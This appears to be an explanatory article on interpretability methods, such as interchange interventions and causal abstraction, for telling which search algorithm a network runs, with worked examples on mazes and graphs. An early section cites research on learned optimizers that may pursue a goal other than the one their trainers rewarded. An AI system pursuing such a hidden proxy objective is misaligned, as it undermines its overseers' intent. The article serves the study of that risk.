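# Inputs and interventions that tell apart search algorithms with identical outputs

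## What it means to say that a network runs a particular search algorithm

A search algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that finds something, such as the shortest route through a maze, by working through possibilities. On a maze where every step has the same length, breadth-first search, Dijkstra's algorithm, Bellman-Ford and value iteration all return the same answers. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on numerical weights that training adjusts. It can learn to return those answers too, without a programmer choosing its procedure. To say that the network runs a particular search algorithm is to claim that the algorithm's steps correspond to something that happens inside the network between the maze and the answer, and correct answers alone do not establish this.

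### Mazes, answers and procedures

A maze can be treated as a graph in which each open cell is a node and an edge joins any two cells that are one step apart. The graph is unweighted if all steps count equally. The length of a path is then its number of steps, and the distance between two cells is the length of a shortest path between them. Suppose a maze has four cells, A, B, C and D, with openings between A and B, A and C, and B and D. The only path from A to D goes through B, so the distance is 2. This is a tree maze, which has no loops and exactly one path between any two cells. Removing the wall between C and D creates a loop. The distance from A to D is still 2, but A–B–D and A–C–D are now both shortest paths, so either is a correct answer to a request for "a shortest path".

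The function that a maze solver computes can be pictured as a table that pairs each maze with its answer. A procedure is a way of arriving at the entries, and many procedures can produce the same table. In the tree maze, one procedure for finding the distance from A to D starts at A and writes on each cell its distance from A, giving 1 on B, 1 on C and 2 on D. Another starts at D and writes distances from D, giving 1 on B, 2 on A and 3 on C. Both report 2, but the first writes 1 on C and the second writes 3. Each of these numbers is a label, which is the distance that an algorithm currently assigns to a node. In some algorithms a label may drop later. A procedure's intermediate state is everything it holds between input and output, including labels and queues of cells still to be processed.

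Two procedures are behaviorally equivalent on a set of inputs if they give the same output on every input in the set. The definition refers to a specific set because procedures that agree on all unweighted mazes may disagree when steps have different weights.

A network has intermediate states too. It receives the maze as a list of numbers, perhaps 1 for a wall and 0 for an opening, and each layer computes a new list from the one before. The last list encodes the answer, and the lists in between are the hidden activations. An experimenter can read all of these numbers and overwrite any of them during a run, but nothing marks a given activation as the label of cell C, if the network computes labels at all.

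### Why the procedure matters

Interest in whether networks search comes partly from AI safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. By that definition, success alone cannot show that something is an optimizer, since a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well without searching.

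Hubinger and colleagues worry that a network which does search may search for something other than what its trainers rewarded. In their toy case, every door in the training mazes is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. The two goals can be told apart only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system a coherent objective, but they leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

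Another motive is prediction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) points out that people observe only a small sample of a system's behavior and usually want to know what it will do elsewhere. If a network runs a known algorithm, one can work out its output on a maze nobody has tried. A match on past outputs alone gives much weaker grounds for predicting new ones.

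### From outputs to interventions

The method for testing such claims grew out of research on language. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their examples depended on how "not" reverses such relations. Dancing implies moving, so not moving implies not dancing. A short algorithm solves all of the examples by finding the relation between the two words that differ, storing it, and reversing it if the sentences contain "not".

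The researchers trained four networks on some of the negated sentences and tested them on word pairs that had not appeared with "not" in training. All four scored between 90 and 96 percent, including a simple baseline that pools word vectors, ignoring their order. The researchers called this weak evidence that the networks compute the relation between the words, because success on such a test has no formal connection to any particular internal structure.

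One way to investigate which algorithm a network runs is to train a probe, a small second model that reads a piece of information off the hidden activations. However, a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues construct a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Its three hidden units hold x+y, x+y+z and z, and the output copies the second unit and ignores the other two. A probe would read x+y off the first unit with perfect accuracy, and someone might conclude that the network adds x to y and then adds z. Overwriting that unit would expose the mistake, because the output would not change.

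The 2020 study therefore went beyond probes and intervened on BERT, a widely used language network, by replacing internal representations from one example with those from another. On large subsets of the examples, BERT's outputs changed as the short algorithm predicted. Vig and others used related interventions the same year to trace gender bias in a language model, and Geiger and collaborators later built the general theory.

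### Causal models, alignments and interchange interventions

A causal model consists of variables and mechanisms. Each variable has a range of possible values, and its mechanism is a rule that computes its value from those of other variables. Input variables are set from outside, and running the model means computing the remaining variables from them. An intervention discards a variable's mechanism, fixes the variable at a chosen value, and computes everything downstream as usual. Both algorithms and networks can be described as causal models. The procedure (x+y)+z has three inputs, an intermediate variable S = x+y, and the output S+z. A network that adds three numbers may have thousands of variables, one for each activation.

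In an interchange intervention, the experimenter records the value that an internal variable takes on one input, the source, and then sets the variable to that value during a run on another input, the base.

Comparing an algorithm with a network also requires an alignment, which specifies the parts of the network's activations that correspond to the algorithm's variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines an alignment as a set of activations for each variable and a function that converts their values into values of the variable. The experimenter calculates the result of each intervention on the algorithm, and runs the network with the corresponding intervention. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment if the two outputs agree for every such intervention.

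This test demands far more than correct outputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction* that when base and source are the same input, copying changes nothing and the test only checks ordinary accuracy. Three digits from 0 to 9 give 1,000 inputs to check for ordinary accuracy, but 1,000,000 pairs of base and source to test for each intermediate variable. Trained networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and others proposed the measure in 2022.

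A network can give the correct output for every input and still fail a test of whether it runs a particular algorithm. *Finding Alignments* describes a small network that computes "p and q" from two inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two hidden units holds a mixture of p and q. The network then adds the two units, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is positive, which gives the correct answer for all four possible inputs.

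Suppose the alignment pairs p with the first hidden unit and q with the second, the base is (false, true), and the source is (true, true). In the algorithm, copying p from the source makes both parts true, so the predicted output is "true". In the network, the first unit takes the value 0.60 from the source while the second keeps its base value of 0.94. Their sum less 1.8 is −0.26, so the network outputs "false". If we rotate the coordinates back by 20 degrees and align p and q with the resulting directions instead of with single units, every intervention gives the output the algorithm predicts.

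The failure was therefore evidence against the combination of algorithm and alignment, and it was the alignment that was wrong. Success also depends on the alignment. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learned alignment can pass such tests by linking directions that are not connected when the network runs normally.

### Two ways to add three numbers

Even when the alignment is settled, a test may fail to distinguish two procedures. Suppose a network adds three numbers without error, and the experimenter has found the activations that hold its intermediate sum. The network might compute (x+y)+z, in which case those activations hold x+y, or it might compute x+(y+z), in which case they hold y+z. Both procedures give the same output on every input, so no list of additions will favor either.

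In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues use the base input (1,2,3), whose ordinary output is 6, and the source input (4,5,6). If the network computes (x+y)+z, the copied value is 4+5 = 9, and adding the base's z gives 9+3 = 12. If it computes x+(y+z), the copied value is 5+6 = 11, and adding the base's x gives 1+11 = 12. An output of 12 therefore fits both hypotheses, though it does rule out some other possibilities. An output of 6 would have meant that the copied activations play no part in the answer, and an output of 15 would have meant that they already hold the source's complete total.

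If the source is (4,5,7) instead, (x+y)+z still predicts 9+3 = 12, but x+(y+z) predicts 1+12 = 13. This is a separating intervention, an interchange intervention for which two algorithms predict different results. Changing one digit of the source made the test informative, with the same network, base input and alignment.

For a base (x,y,z) and a source (x′,y′,z′), the two predictions are x′+y′+z and x+y′+z′, which differ by (x′−x) − (z′−z). They are equal exactly when the first and third numbers change by the same amount, as they do from (1,2,3) to (4,5,6), where every number rises by 3. The Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a different pair, base (1,3,5) and source (4,5,6), for which (x+y)+z predicts 14. The lab does not consider the rival procedure, x+(y+z), but it would predict 12, so this pair happens to separate the two. Most pairs also separate them, and only about 7 percent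 produce a tie when the digits are drawn at random from 0 to 9.

Whether an intervention separates also depends on which rivals are in play. A third procedure, (x+z)+y, adds the outer numbers first. For the base (1,2,3) the predictions are:

| Source input | (x+y)+z | x+(y+z) | (x+z)+y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,5,6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (4,5,7) | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| (4,6,8) | 13 | 15 | 14 |

The source (4,5,7) distinguishes (x+y)+z from x+(y+z), but not x+(y+z) from (x+z)+y. The source (4,6,8) distinguishes all three because x, y and z each change by a different amount.

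IIA also depends on the choice of inputs. If an experimenter always made the source by adding a constant to every number in the base, the same network could have an IIA of 100 percent for all three procedures. A high score is evidence for one algorithm over another only if the tests include pairs on which the two algorithms' predictions differ.

### The same question for search

If a network returns the correct distance on every maze tried, and several search algorithms would do the same, those results don't show which algorithm it runs. Sometimes a separating input, on which two algorithms differ in output or in intermediate state, is enough to tell them apart. If they differ only in intermediate state, the experimenter has to look inside the network, then overwrite the state found there to learn whether the network uses it.

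In the four-cell tree maze, labeling outward from A puts a 1 on cell C, and labeling outward from D puts a 3 there, so the maze is a separating input for the two procedures. But C lies at a dead end, and neither procedure uses its label to obtain the distance from A to D, so overwriting that label would leave the answer at 2 in both cases. To separate the procedures through the output, an intervention must target a value on which the output depends, such as the label on B, and replace it with a source value for which the two procedures would give different distances.

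## Why four search algorithms agree on unweighted graphs

On an unweighted graph, even the intermediate labels of breadth-first search, Dijkstra's algorithm, Bellman-Ford and value iteration are more alike than the algorithms' procedures suggest. Breadth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm usually process one node at a time and keep track of the nodes still waiting, while Bellman-Ford and value iteration recompute every node in each round. The four algorithms therefore seem to have less in common than the two labelings of the four-cell maze, which came from a single procedure run from opposite ends.

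### The four update rules

*On the History of the Shortest Path Problem* (Schrijver, 2012) describes a general scheme from Ford in 1956 that covers both Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman-Ford. The start node s gets the label 0 and every other node gets infinity, meaning that no route to it has been found yet. The scheme then repeatedly finds an edge from a node u to a node v where u's label plus the edge's length is less than v's label, and relaxes the edge by lowering v's label to that sum. When no edge can be relaxed, the labels are the distances from s. Ford did not specify which edge to relax next, and Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman-Ford are two rules for choosing it.

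The order of relaxations affects how long the search takes more than it affects what the search finds. Every finite label is the length of some path from s, so no label can fall below the true distance. The textbook chapter *Shortest Paths* proves that a node's label is correct once the algorithm has relaxed the edges of some shortest path to it, in order from s, whatever other edges it relaxed in between.

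**Breadth-first search** stores a queue, a visited set and a label for each node it has reached. At the start, the queue and the visited set contain only s, whose label is 0. In each step, the algorithm removes the node u at the front of the queue. For each neighbor v of u that is not in the visited set, it labels v with label(u) + 1, adds v to the visited set and puts v at the back of the queue. The search ends when the queue is empty.

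The queue is one way to implement a procedure that E. F. Moore of Bell Laboratories presented in 1957. Moore, as quoted by Schrijver, said the problem arose when a visitor asked why Claude Shannon's maze-solving machine did not always find the shortest path. Moore's Algorithm A labels the starting point 0 and then, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, gives the label k + 1 to every unlabeled node next to a node labeled k. It has no queue and treats all nodes at the same distance together, though Moore noted that a digital computer would do the steps one at a time.

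**Dijkstra's algorithm** stores a label for every node and a set of settled nodes, whose labels are final. Each step settles the unsettled node u with the smallest label and relaxes every edge out of it, which sets the label of each neighbor v to the smaller of label(v) and label(u) + w(u,v), where w(u,v) is the length of the edge. In *A Note on Two Problems in Connexion with Graphs*, Dijkstra (1959) divides the nodes into a set A with known shortest paths, a set B of nodes next to A with provisional distances, and a set C with all the rest. Each step moves the nearest node of B into A. Implementations usually keep B in a priority queue, which always removes the entry with the smallest label first. The algorithm requires that no edge have a negative length.

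**Bellman-Ford** stores only labels. In each round, every node v receives the smallest of its old label and the sums label(u) + w(u,v) over its neighbors u. The sums use the labels from the end of the previous round. This rule suits graph neural networks, in which each node repeatedly updates a list of numbers from its neighbors' lists. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) studies such a network whose layers take a minimum over neighbors, so one layer has the form of one Bellman-Ford round. The source node starts at 0 and every other node at 1000, a stand-in for infinity that exceeds the length of any path.

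**Value iteration** comes from planning, where the value of a state is the best total reward obtainable from it. In a maze, each cell is a state. If every step costs 1, the rule for any cell v other than the goal is

V(v) = the largest value of V(u) − 1 over all neighbors u of v,

and the goal's value stays fixed at 0. Without that exception, the rule would set the goal's value one below that of its best neighbor. Each round applies the rule to all cells at once, using the values from the previous round. The final value of a cell is minus its distance to the goal. The minus sign is a convention: the textbook section *Discrete Optimal Planning* describes the choice between minimizing costs and maximizing rewards as arbitrary and symmetric.

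### The four algorithms on a six-node ring

One example is a ring of six nodes with the edges s–p, s–q, p–a, q–b, a–x and b–x. Two three-step routes lead from s to x, s–p–a–x and s–q–b–x. The distances from s are 0 for s, 1 for p and q, 2 for a and b, and 3 for x. All the runs below start from s, which is the goal for value iteration.

If breadth-first search looks at p before q, it goes through these steps:

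| Node taken from the queue | New labels | Queue afterwards, with labels |
|---|---|---|
| s | p = 1, q = 1 | p (1), q (1) |
| p | a = 2 | q (1), a (2) |
| q | b = 2 | a (2), b (2) |
| a | x = 3 | b (2), x (3) |
| b | none | x (3) |
| x | none | empty |

Dijkstra's algorithm produces the same table if it also breaks ties by taking p before q and a before b, because the node at the front of the queue always has the smallest label. The two algorithms differ only in why they leave x unchanged when they process b. Breadth-first search skips x because x is in the visited set. Dijkstra's algorithm calculates 2 + 1 = 3 and leaves x unchanged because this is not less than x's label of 3.

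The order of the queue is essential. Saia's *Single Source Shortest Paths* presents a general traversal that keeps edges in a "bag". The traversal becomes breadth-first search if the bag is a queue, or depth-first search if it is a stack, which removes the newest entry first. On the ring, a search with a stack can reach p by the five-step path s, q, b, x, a, p, even though p is next to s.

Bellman-Ford and value iteration treat p and q alike in every round, and likewise a and b. Here value iteration starts with minus infinity on every node except s:

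| Round | Bellman-Ford: s; p and q; a and b; x | Value iteration: s; p and q; a and b; x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0; ∞; ∞; ∞ | 0; −∞; −∞; −∞ |
| 1 | 0; 1; ∞; ∞ | 0; −1; −∞; −∞ |
| 2 | 0; 1; 2; ∞ | 0; −1; −2; −∞ |
| 3 | 0; 1; 2; 3 | 0; −1; −2; −3 |
| 4 | 0; 1; 2; 3 | 0; −1; −2; −3 |

### Why unit steps make them agree

The proofs rest on two facts about distances in an unweighted graph. First, the distances of two neighbors from s differ by at most 1, because each is one step from the other. Second, every node reachable from s, except s itself, has a neighbor one step closer to s, namely the node before it on a shortest path from s.

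The claim for Bellman-Ford is that after k rounds a node's label is its true distance if that distance is at most k, and infinity otherwise. This is true at the start, when only s has a finite label. Suppose it is true after k rounds, and take a node v at distance d from s.

- If d is at most k, v's label is already correct, and no later relaxation can push it below the true distance.
- If d = k + 1, v has a neighbor at distance k, which holds the label k, so v receives k + 1. No neighbor offers less.
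- If d is greater than k + 1, all of v's neighbors are more than k steps from s and still hold infinity, so v does too.

The claim is therefore true after k + 1 rounds as well, and by induction after any number of rounds.

Each label therefore drops only once, from infinity to the true distance, in the round whose number equals that distance. Moore's Algorithm A writes the same labels at the same stages. Schrijver describes Moore's Algorithm D, which is for weighted graphs, as a refinement of Bellman's method that follows edges only from nodes whose labels fell in the previous round. When all edges have length 1, the nodes whose labels fell in round k are the nodes at distance k, so Algorithm D does the same work as Algorithm A.

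This result depends on updating all the nodes simultaneously. Many descriptions of Bellman-Ford, including Schrijver's, process the edges one at a time and use each new label immediately. Suppose such a pass goes around the ring from s through p, a, x and b to q before it considers the edge from s to q. It labels b with 4 and q with 5, and the algorithm later lowers these labels to 2 and 1. The final distances are still right, but finite labels have changed on an unweighted graph. So an experimenter who sees a network revise a distance estimate cannot rule out every version of Bellman-Ford.

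In Dijkstra's algorithm, if the unsettled nodes with finite labels are listed in the order the search reached them, their labels never decrease along the list and take at most two values, m and m + 1. This is true when the list contains only s. Suppose it is true at some later point and the algorithm settles the node at the front, whose label is m. Each neighbor whose label is still infinity receives m + 1 and joins the back of the list, where it keeps the labels in order because none of them exceeds m + 1. A neighbor already on the list has label m or m + 1, and a settled neighbor has label m or less, so m + 1 would not lower either label. The labels on the list are therefore still in order and still between m and m + 1.

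The node that has been in the queue longest thus always has the smallest label, or ties for it, so Dijkstra's priority queue behaves like the first-in-first-out queue of breadth-first search. If Dijkstra's algorithm breaks ties by order of arrival, and both algorithms examine neighbors in the same order, they process nodes in the same order and assign the same labels. Another tie-breaking rule can change the order among nodes at the same distance, but all nodes at distance m still come before any node at distance m + 1. When edge lengths differ, the node that has been in the queue longest may not have the smallest label. In a worked example in *Shortest Paths*, a queued node has the label 10 until a shorter route lowers it to 6.

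The final answers also agree for a more general reason. When any of the four algorithms can make no more changes, s has label 0 and every other node's label is 1 plus the smallest label among its neighbors (after a change of sign for value iteration). In a connected graph, only the true distances satisfy these equations. A walk that starts at any node and keeps moving to a neighbor whose label is lower by 1 must end, because labels cannot be negative, and it can end only at s. The first node's label is therefore the length of a real path to s, so it is at least the distance. It is also at most the distance, because labels rise by at most 1 per step along a shortest path from s.

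Schrijver credits the result for general edge lengths to a 1956 book by Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten. *Dijkstra's Algorithm revisited* calls Dijkstra's algorithm a clever method for solving this kind of equation. Any procedure that continues until the equations hold will return the distances, no matter what it did beforehand. Many more algorithms than these four are therefore consistent with a network's correct answers.

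### Starting values and discounts in value iteration

Value iteration that starts from minus infinity is Bellman-Ford with the sign changed, because maximizing negative distances is the same as minimizing positive ones. Unlike value iteration, Bellman-Ford also includes a node's old label among the candidates. This makes no difference here, because a node that already holds its true distance gets the same number again from its closer neighbor.

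Many implementations start value iteration at zero instead. On the ring, the values then develop quite differently, as the middle column shows. The right-hand column is for a discounted version, described below.

| Round | Started at zero: s; p and q; a and b; x | Discount 0.9, goal value 1: s; p and q; a and b; x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0; 0; 0; 0 | 1; 0; 0; 0 |
| 1 | 0; −1; −1; −1 | 1; 0.9; 0; 0 |
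| 2 | 0; −1; −2; −2 | 1; 0.9; 0.81; 0 |
| 3 | 0; −1; −2; −3 | 1; 0.9; 0.81; 0.729 |
| 4 | 0; −1; −2; −3 | 1; 0.9; 0.81; 0.729 |

If all values start at zero, a node at distance d holds −min(k, d) after k rounds. This again follows by induction, because the best neighbor of a node at distance d is at distance d − 1 and holds −min(k, d − 1), and subtracting 1 gives −min(k + 1, d). Finite values now do change, with x passing through −1 and −2 before it reaches −3. The distance estimate min(k, d) approaches the true distance from below, unlike Bellman-Ford's labels, which are never too small.

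In value iteration from zero, as in Bellman-Ford, the value on x is the last to become correct, in round 3. But value iteration distinguishes the nodes it has just reached from those it has not reached one round later than Bellman-Ford does. After round 2 of value iteration, a, b and x all hold −2, although a and b are two steps from the goal and x is three steps away. In Bellman-Ford, all three nodes hold infinity after round 1, but a and b differ from x after round 2.

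The lag is easier to understand with an arbitrary starting value. Suppose value iteration uses positive costs and every node except the goal starts at B. After k rounds, every node at distance k or less holds its distance, and every node farther away holds B + k. With B = 1000, the starting value He and colleagues use, an unreached node would hold 1002 after two rounds of this rule, which is clearly too large to be a distance in a small maze. With B = 0, it would hold 2, which is also the correct label for a node at distance 2.

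Bellman's starting values shift the round numbers in the opposite direction. According to Schrijver, he started each city with the length of its direct road to the destination. One round starting from infinity produces the same labels, so Bellman's round 0 is round 1 in the ring's table. An experimenter comparing network layers with rounds has to allow for such shifts before concluding that the labels do not match.

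Value iteration can also use a discount g between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the goal's value stays at 1, all other nodes start at 0, and steps carry no penalty. Each round sets the value V(v) of each non-goal node v to g times the largest value among its neighbors. After k rounds, a node at distance d has the value g^d if d is at most k, and 0 otherwise. For a nonzero value, the distance is log V(v) / log g, so a value of 0.729 with g = 0.9 means a distance of 3 steps.

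These values carry the same information as Bellman-Ford's labels, but on a different scale. The values for distances 1 and 2 differ by 0.09, while those for distances 20 and 21 differ by only about 0.012. A probe designed for activations that rise in proportion to distance could therefore do badly on a network that stores every distance.

### Which differences remain

Two states can look different but store the same information. We call one state a recoding of another if a fixed rule converts each into the other using only the stored values and the number of rounds so far. The rule must not use the maze, because anyone with the maze can compute every algorithm's state from scratch.

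Changing the sign is a recoding, and so is replacing d with g to the power d. Breadth-first search's visited set adds no information to its labels, since a node is in the set exactly when it has a label. Value iteration from zero is not a recoding of Bellman-Ford at the same round. Bellman-Ford's labels after round 2 determine all of value iteration's values, but a node with a value of −2 after round 2 could be two steps from the goal or ten.

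A search can also use on/off flags instead of numeric labels. *Critical Percolation as a Framework to Analyze the Training of Deep Networks* (Ringel and de Bem, 2018) constructs an image-processing network that decides whether a path connects two places in a maze. Each cell has an activation close to either 0 or 1. In every layer, an open cell switches on if it or one of its four neighbors was on in the layer before, so the activated region spreads outward by one step per layer. The paper describes this as breadth-first search, but on the ring all six nodes would be on after three layers, and the activations in that layer would not show which nodes are closer to s.

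The distance can still be recovered from the sequence of layers. According to Schrijver, Shimbel noted in 1953 that the distance between two points is the number of stages at which neither has yet reached the other. On the ring, x is off at stages 0, 1 and 2, so its distance is 3. A network that stores flags and one that stores labels therefore differ in what a single layer contains, even if both run breadth-first search.

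Breadth-first search with a queue processes one node at a time, while Bellman-Ford updates all nodes in each round. After breadth-first search has processed s and p, node a has the label 2 and node b has no label. Bellman-Ford never reaches this state on the ring because it labels a and b in the same round. The queue also records progress that the labels don't show. When breadth-first search processes b and then x, the queue shrinks from two nodes to none, but no label changes.

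Whether a search processes nodes one at a time depends more on the implementation than on the algorithm's name, since Moore's version of breadth-first search handles a whole level at once. Processing nodes one at a time does save work. *Graph Search Methods* points out that value iteration often wastes most of its time on states whose values do not change. On the ring, four rounds from minus infinity recompute five values each, and only five of those 20 computations change a value. *Dijkstra Revisited* derives Dijkstra's algorithm from value iteration by concentrating on where values change. Nodes that the search has not reached remain at infinity, and nodes whose values have stopped changing need no more updates.

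Breadth-first search with a queue and Dijkstra's algorithm also use their labels differently. Dijkstra's algorithm compares labels to choose the next node, while breadth-first search takes nodes in the order they entered the queue and uses a node's label only to calculate its neighbors' labels. Both rules select the same node on an unweighted graph, so this difference has no effect unless edge lengths change or an experimenter overwrites a label.

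Value iteration usually works backward from the goal, and textbook versions of the other three algorithms work forward from the start, but all four can work in either direction. The section *Backward value iteration* computes the cost remaining to the goal, and its companion section *Forward value iteration* computes the cost accumulated since the start. Bellman's original equations likewise give the time from each city to a fixed destination.

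The direction of the search affects what the nodes store, although this is hard to see on the ring. If s is the start and x the goal, the nodes s, p, q, a, b and x have distances 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 from s, and 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 to x. Subtracting either distance from 3 gives the other, but only because every node of the ring lies on a shortest path from s to x. In the four-cell maze, the two labels of cell C, 1 and 3, add up to 4, although A and D are only 2 steps apart. When a graph has dead ends or detours like this, subtraction no longer converts one labeling into the other. Even on the ring, a forward search has reached p and q after one round, while a backward search has reached a and b.

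Moore's Algorithm A stops as soon as the destination has a label. If x is the destination and the computer works serially, that happens when the search processes a, before it gets to b. Dijkstra's version stops only when the destination moves into the set of settled nodes, so it also processes b. Bellman-Ford can either run for one round fewer than the number of nodes, which would be five rounds on the ring, or stop after a round without changes, which would be round 4.

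A network with a fixed number of layers may have to stop before the search is complete. In the construction by Ringel and de Bem, a network with d layers recognizes a solvable maze only if the shortest path has at most d steps. Algorithms that agree when they run to completion can give different answers when stopped early. After two rounds on the ring, Bellman-Ford still assigns infinity to x, while value iteration from zero assigns −2. Value iteration from zero also never converges if walls cut off a region of two or more connected cells from the goal, because the values in that region fall by 1 every round.

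If the output is a path, the ring has two correct answers. Breadth-first search that stores predecessors returns s–p–a–x if it visits p first and s–q–b–x if it visits q first. Dijkstra's algorithm depends on the order of p and q in the same way. In Bellman-Ford, x can get the label 3 from either a or b in the same round, so the implementation must pick one as x's predecessor. Value iteration stores no predecessors, so a solver that traces a path from x back to s must choose between two neighbors with equal values. All four algorithms can return either path, so a network's choice between them is evidence only about how it breaks ties.

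## Edited inputs that make the algorithms diverge

The agreement between the four algorithms depends on every step having the same length, every move succeeding, and a route always existing. If an experimenter removes one of these conditions, one algorithm's answer may change while another's stays the same, and the network's output is then enough to test which of the two it resembles. Other edits change only the labels or the order of processing, so the experimenter must also read the hidden activations. The input format limits the possible edits, since a grid of walls and openings can't represent a step of length 10.

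### A long edge beside a cheap detour

A graph has four nodes, s, a, b and c. The edges s–a, a–b and b–c have length 1, and a direct edge s–c has length 10. Breadth-first search ignores lengths, so it reaches c in its first step and returns the direct edge. Dijkstra's algorithm, Bellman-Ford and value iteration all find the shortest route, which goes through a and b and has length 3.

Bellman-Ford gets there by correcting itself:

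| Round | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 1 | ∞ | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Unlike on an unweighted graph, c's label now drops twice, from infinity to 10 and later from 10 to 3. A network that stops after two rounds would still output 10, the total weight of the route that breadth-first search takes, so the experimenter must allow enough rounds before interpreting the answer.

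Dijkstra's algorithm also keeps c's label at 10 until it processes b, so that label does not distinguish it from Bellman-Ford. Adding a fifth node, d, with an edge of length 1 from c does distinguish them. Bellman-Ford uses c's provisional label at once, so d's label is ∞, 11, 11 and 4 after rounds 1 to 4. Dijkstra's algorithm relaxes the edges out of c only after it has settled c at 3, so d's label goes straight from ∞ to 4. The outputs agree, but a provisional 11 on d would be evidence that the algorithm is not Dijkstra's.

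Value iteration with c as its goal depends on the starting values, as it did on the ring. If it starts from minus infinity, s holds −10, −10 and −3 after rounds 1, 2 and 3. If it starts from zero, s holds −1, −2 and −3, and the 10 never appears.

Adding lengths to a graph does not by itself separate breadth-first search from the others. If the direct edge had length 2, breadth-first search would return the shortest route, meaning the one with the smallest total length. At length 3 the two routes would tie, and breadth-first search would choose wrongly only above 3. Multiplying every length by the same positive number changes the distances but not the ranking of the routes. A test set with random lengths can contain many graphs on which the route with the fewest edges is also the shortest, and a network's chosen routes on those graphs do not help tell this pair of algorithms apart.

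### Negative lengths

An edge with negative length reduces the total length of any route that crosses it. Suppose the graph has four one-way edges: s to a with length 1, s to b with length 2, b to a with length −2, and a to c with length 1. The shortest route from s to a goes through b and has length 0, and continuing to c brings the length to 1.

Dijkstra's algorithm starts at s and labels a with 1 and b with 2. It settles a, which has the smaller label, and labels c with 2. When it later processes b, the edge to a gives a total of 2 − 2 = 0, but a version that never reopens settled nodes keeps a = 1 and ends with c = 2. Bellman-Ford has no settled set, so it can still update a. After round 1, a = 1 and b = 2. After round 2, a = 0 and c = 2. In round 3, the lower label on a reduces c to 1. Value iteration, run backward from c, also gives a total of 1 from s.

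The phrase "without reopening" is necessary because versions of Dijkstra's algorithm treat settled nodes differently. Some lower a settled node's label but do not process the node again, and would end with a = 0 and c = 2. Others put the node back in the queue and reach Bellman-Ford's answer. All of these versions agree on non-negative lengths, but to predict the result on this graph, we need to specify which version of Dijkstra's algorithm the candidate is.

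The choice of node also matters. At c, breadth-first search counts two steps and Dijkstra's algorithm without reopening reports a distance of 2, so an experimenter who checks only c can't tell them apart. Checking b distinguishes them, because breadth-first search counts one step there while Dijkstra's algorithm still reports 2.

The format for this edit must allow negative numbers and one-way edges. If a traveler could cross the edge between a and b in both directions at −2 each way, every round trip would lower the total by 4, so no route would have the lowest total.

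### Moves that can fail

Suppose two corridors lead from the start to the goal. The short one is four moves long, but each attempted move fails half the time and leaves the traveler in the same cell. The long one is six moves long, and every move succeeds. If E is the average number of attempts needed to get past one unreliable step, then E = 1 + E/2, because the traveler makes one attempt and half the time has to try the step again. So E = 2, and the short corridor takes 8 attempts on average, while the long one takes 6.

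Value iteration can take this into account because its general form averages over possible outcomes. For a move that succeeds with probability p, the value of trying it from cell v is −1 + p × V(next cell) + (1 − p) × V(v), and V(v) becomes the largest of these values over the available moves. With all values starting at zero, value iteration takes the six reliable moves. Breadth-first search takes the four unreliable ones, as do Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman-Ford if every edge in the input has length 1.

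The intermediate values also differ. In the unreliable corridor, the value of the cell next to the goal is −1, then −1.5, then −1.75, halving its distance from −2 each round. None of the searches over unit edges produces fractions.

Starting from minus infinity fails here because the cell next to the goal averages the goal's 0 with its own old value of minus infinity, which gives minus infinity in every round. This version still picks the six-move corridor, but only because no cell in the unreliable corridor ever gets a finite value. It would pick the six-move corridor even if the unreliable one had just two moves and cost 4.

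To separate the algorithms, the input must give each unreliable edge's chance of success instead of its average cost. If the experimenter writes the average cost of 2 on each of these edges, Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman-Ford compare 8 with 6 and choose correctly. In a stronger version, a failed move can carry the traveler sideways into another cell. The average cost of the move then depends on how far that cell is from the goal, which nobody knows before the search, so no edge cost set in advance can replace the calculation.

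### Cells with no route to the goal

Closing a wall can cut off part of a maze. Suppose two cells open onto each other but have no connection to the rest. Value iteration that starts from zero without a discount keeps lowering such cells, while the other algorithms leave them unchanged:

| Algorithm | Cut-off cells after 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration from zero | −10 | −20 |
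| Value iteration from minus infinity | −∞ | −∞ |
| Discounted value iteration from zero | 0 | 0 |
| Bellman-Ford | ∞ | ∞ |

Breadth-first search never reaches cut-off cells and gives them no label. If a network can repeat its layers, one possible test is to run it for twice as long and see whether its estimate for a cut-off cell doubles.

The algorithms still differ when 1000 stands in for infinity, as in the network that He and colleagues study. Bellman-Ford can keep a node's old label, so it leaves the cut-off cells at 1000, while value iteration on costs would raise them to 1010 after ten rounds. A lone cut-off cell is a poor test because it has no neighbor from which to compute a new value, so the result depends on how the programmer handled that case.

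In a grid, walls can easily cut the start off from the goal, but the output format is harder to get right. If the network must always draw a path, it has no correct answer for such a grid, and whatever it draws is hard to compare with any algorithm. The test works best when the network gives an output such as a number for every cell, or has an explicit answer for "no route".

### Loops and dead-end filling

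Dead-end filling solves mazes without measuring distance. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* describes a procedure that, at each step, discards every cell with only one remaining neighbor, except the start and the goal. It stops when there are no more cells to discard, and the remaining cells are its answer. It needs no queue or labels, only a record of which cells are still open.

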